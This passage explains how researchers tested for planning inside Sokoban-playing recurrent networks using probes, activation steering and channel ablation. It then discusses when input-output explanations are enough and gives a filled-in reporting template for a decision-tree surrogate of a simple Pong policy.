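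Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these networks. It has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at one square what would happen there later. One kind of probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, or that it would never move there.

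These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so their accuracy didn't come from the board position alone. Their predictions also improved during the extra thinking time, as expected if the network were refining a plan. But these results were only correlations, so the activations might have reflected the coming moves without influencing them.

To test for influence, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. A probe has a vector of weights *w_k* for each of its possible answers *k*, and adding this vector to the activations *g* at a square,

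$$g' = g + w_k,$$

pushes them towards that answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
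|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random vectors alone sometimes sent the agent the long way round. Results with random vectors also varied widely between sets. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer and strong for the agent's route in every layer. In the examples the researchers show, the plan decoded from the network with probes changed along with the behaviour.

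This establishes that the network holds information about its future moves while it is choosing the current one, and that changing that information changes what it does later. No copy of the network's inputs and outputs could establish this. Bush and colleagues use "planning" to mean forming possible future actions, evaluating their consequences and acting on the result. Their evidence for the evaluation step is less direct because it comes mostly from examples in which the network drops an unworkable route.

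In a related study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which would look pointless from outside but gives it more time to compute. A decision tree could reproduce the circling without showing the reason for it.

A probe can rely on features that are merely correlated with the ones the network uses, as a tree does when it tests the ball instead of the opponent's paddle. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 of their network's channels, each of which has one activation per square. They identified 59 as "path channels", where a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent there will move in a particular direction. Earlier probes had also given weight to channels that were only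 correlated with the plan. Directly altering the box channels changed the network's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

The researchers also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute short-term information from what it had just observed to keep the activations close to normal. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't account for the difference.

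They then traced how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. If this account is right, strengthening those weights should help the network sustain longer paths. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights by 1.4. One level is a small test, but few explanations of a policy have led to a successful prediction so far outside the training conditions.

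Even this account is partial. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and they studied only one network in detail, though they found the same main mechanisms in four others. Verbal descriptions of activations need similar caution. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that checks a sentence about an activation by trying to reconstruct the activation from it. The sentence has to identify the activation but needn't correctly describe what it does, so a false clause can score as well as a true one, whereas altering the activation tests the clause directly.

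### When inputs and outputs are enough

It took several papers to reach a partial understanding of one kind of Sokoban network, and few engineers can spend that much effort on a controller. They can reasonably reply that they care what the network does, not how it does it. For many purposes they are right:

- To predict actions in ordinary operation, they need a tree with high action fidelity on the network's visited states.
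- To replace the network with the tree, they need to test the tree's own performance.
- To find out whether the network depends on a particular sensor, they can change the sensor's reading and run the network.
- To look for faults, they can use any explanation that suggests where to look, as long as they confirm each suspicion on the network.

Access to the internals may not help with some of these tasks. When Liu and Yang let their auditor see the weights of two small neural networks, the *R*² of its surrogates rose only from 0.947 to 0.951.

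Evidence from inside the network is necessary when a claim is about how the network chooses actions, such as whether it plans ahead or why the agent walks in circles. This evidence also helps predict behaviour in situations that nobody can sample, or after someone edits the network.

### A reporting template

The filled-in template below covers the tree that tests only the ball in the stripped-down version of Pong. The scores are exact because the example specifies how often each state occurs. A report on a real network should also give the number of independent episodes and a confidence interval for each score.

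| Item to report | Entry for the two-feature example |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does the network move the paddle up? |
| Network and output explained | Deterministic policy; probability of moving up |
| Features available to the tree | B (ball above the agent's paddle) and E (opponent's paddle above the agent's paddle) |
| States covered | The network's visited states; B and E differ in 1% of them |
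| Shapley values, with B and E both yes | Marginal, with visited states as background. Network: B 0, E 0.5. Tree: B 0.5, E 0 |
| Tree | One test (B), two leaves |
| Action fidelity | 99%; always choosing the most common action would score 50% |
| Agreement by action | Recall of 99% for "up" and 99% for "not up" |
| Fidelity on the tree's own visited states; return | Not measured |
| Where they disagree | Every state in which B and E differ |
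| Change to the feature the tree tests | Reversing B changes the tree's action in 100% of states and the network's in 0% |
| Change to the feature the tree omits | Reversing E changes the tree's action in 0% of states and the network's in 100% |
| Attribution agreement | *r* = 0 over single reversals of B and E |
| Planted-rule test | Not done; no evidence on what else the method might miss |
| Internal test | Not done; no claim about how the network computes its action |
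| Claims supported | The tree predicts the network's action in 99% of visited states. The network's action depends on E and not on B |
| Claim rejected | "The network moves up because the ball is above its paddle" |
| Conditions for use | Use the tree only for prediction, and only while the opponent keeps following the ball |
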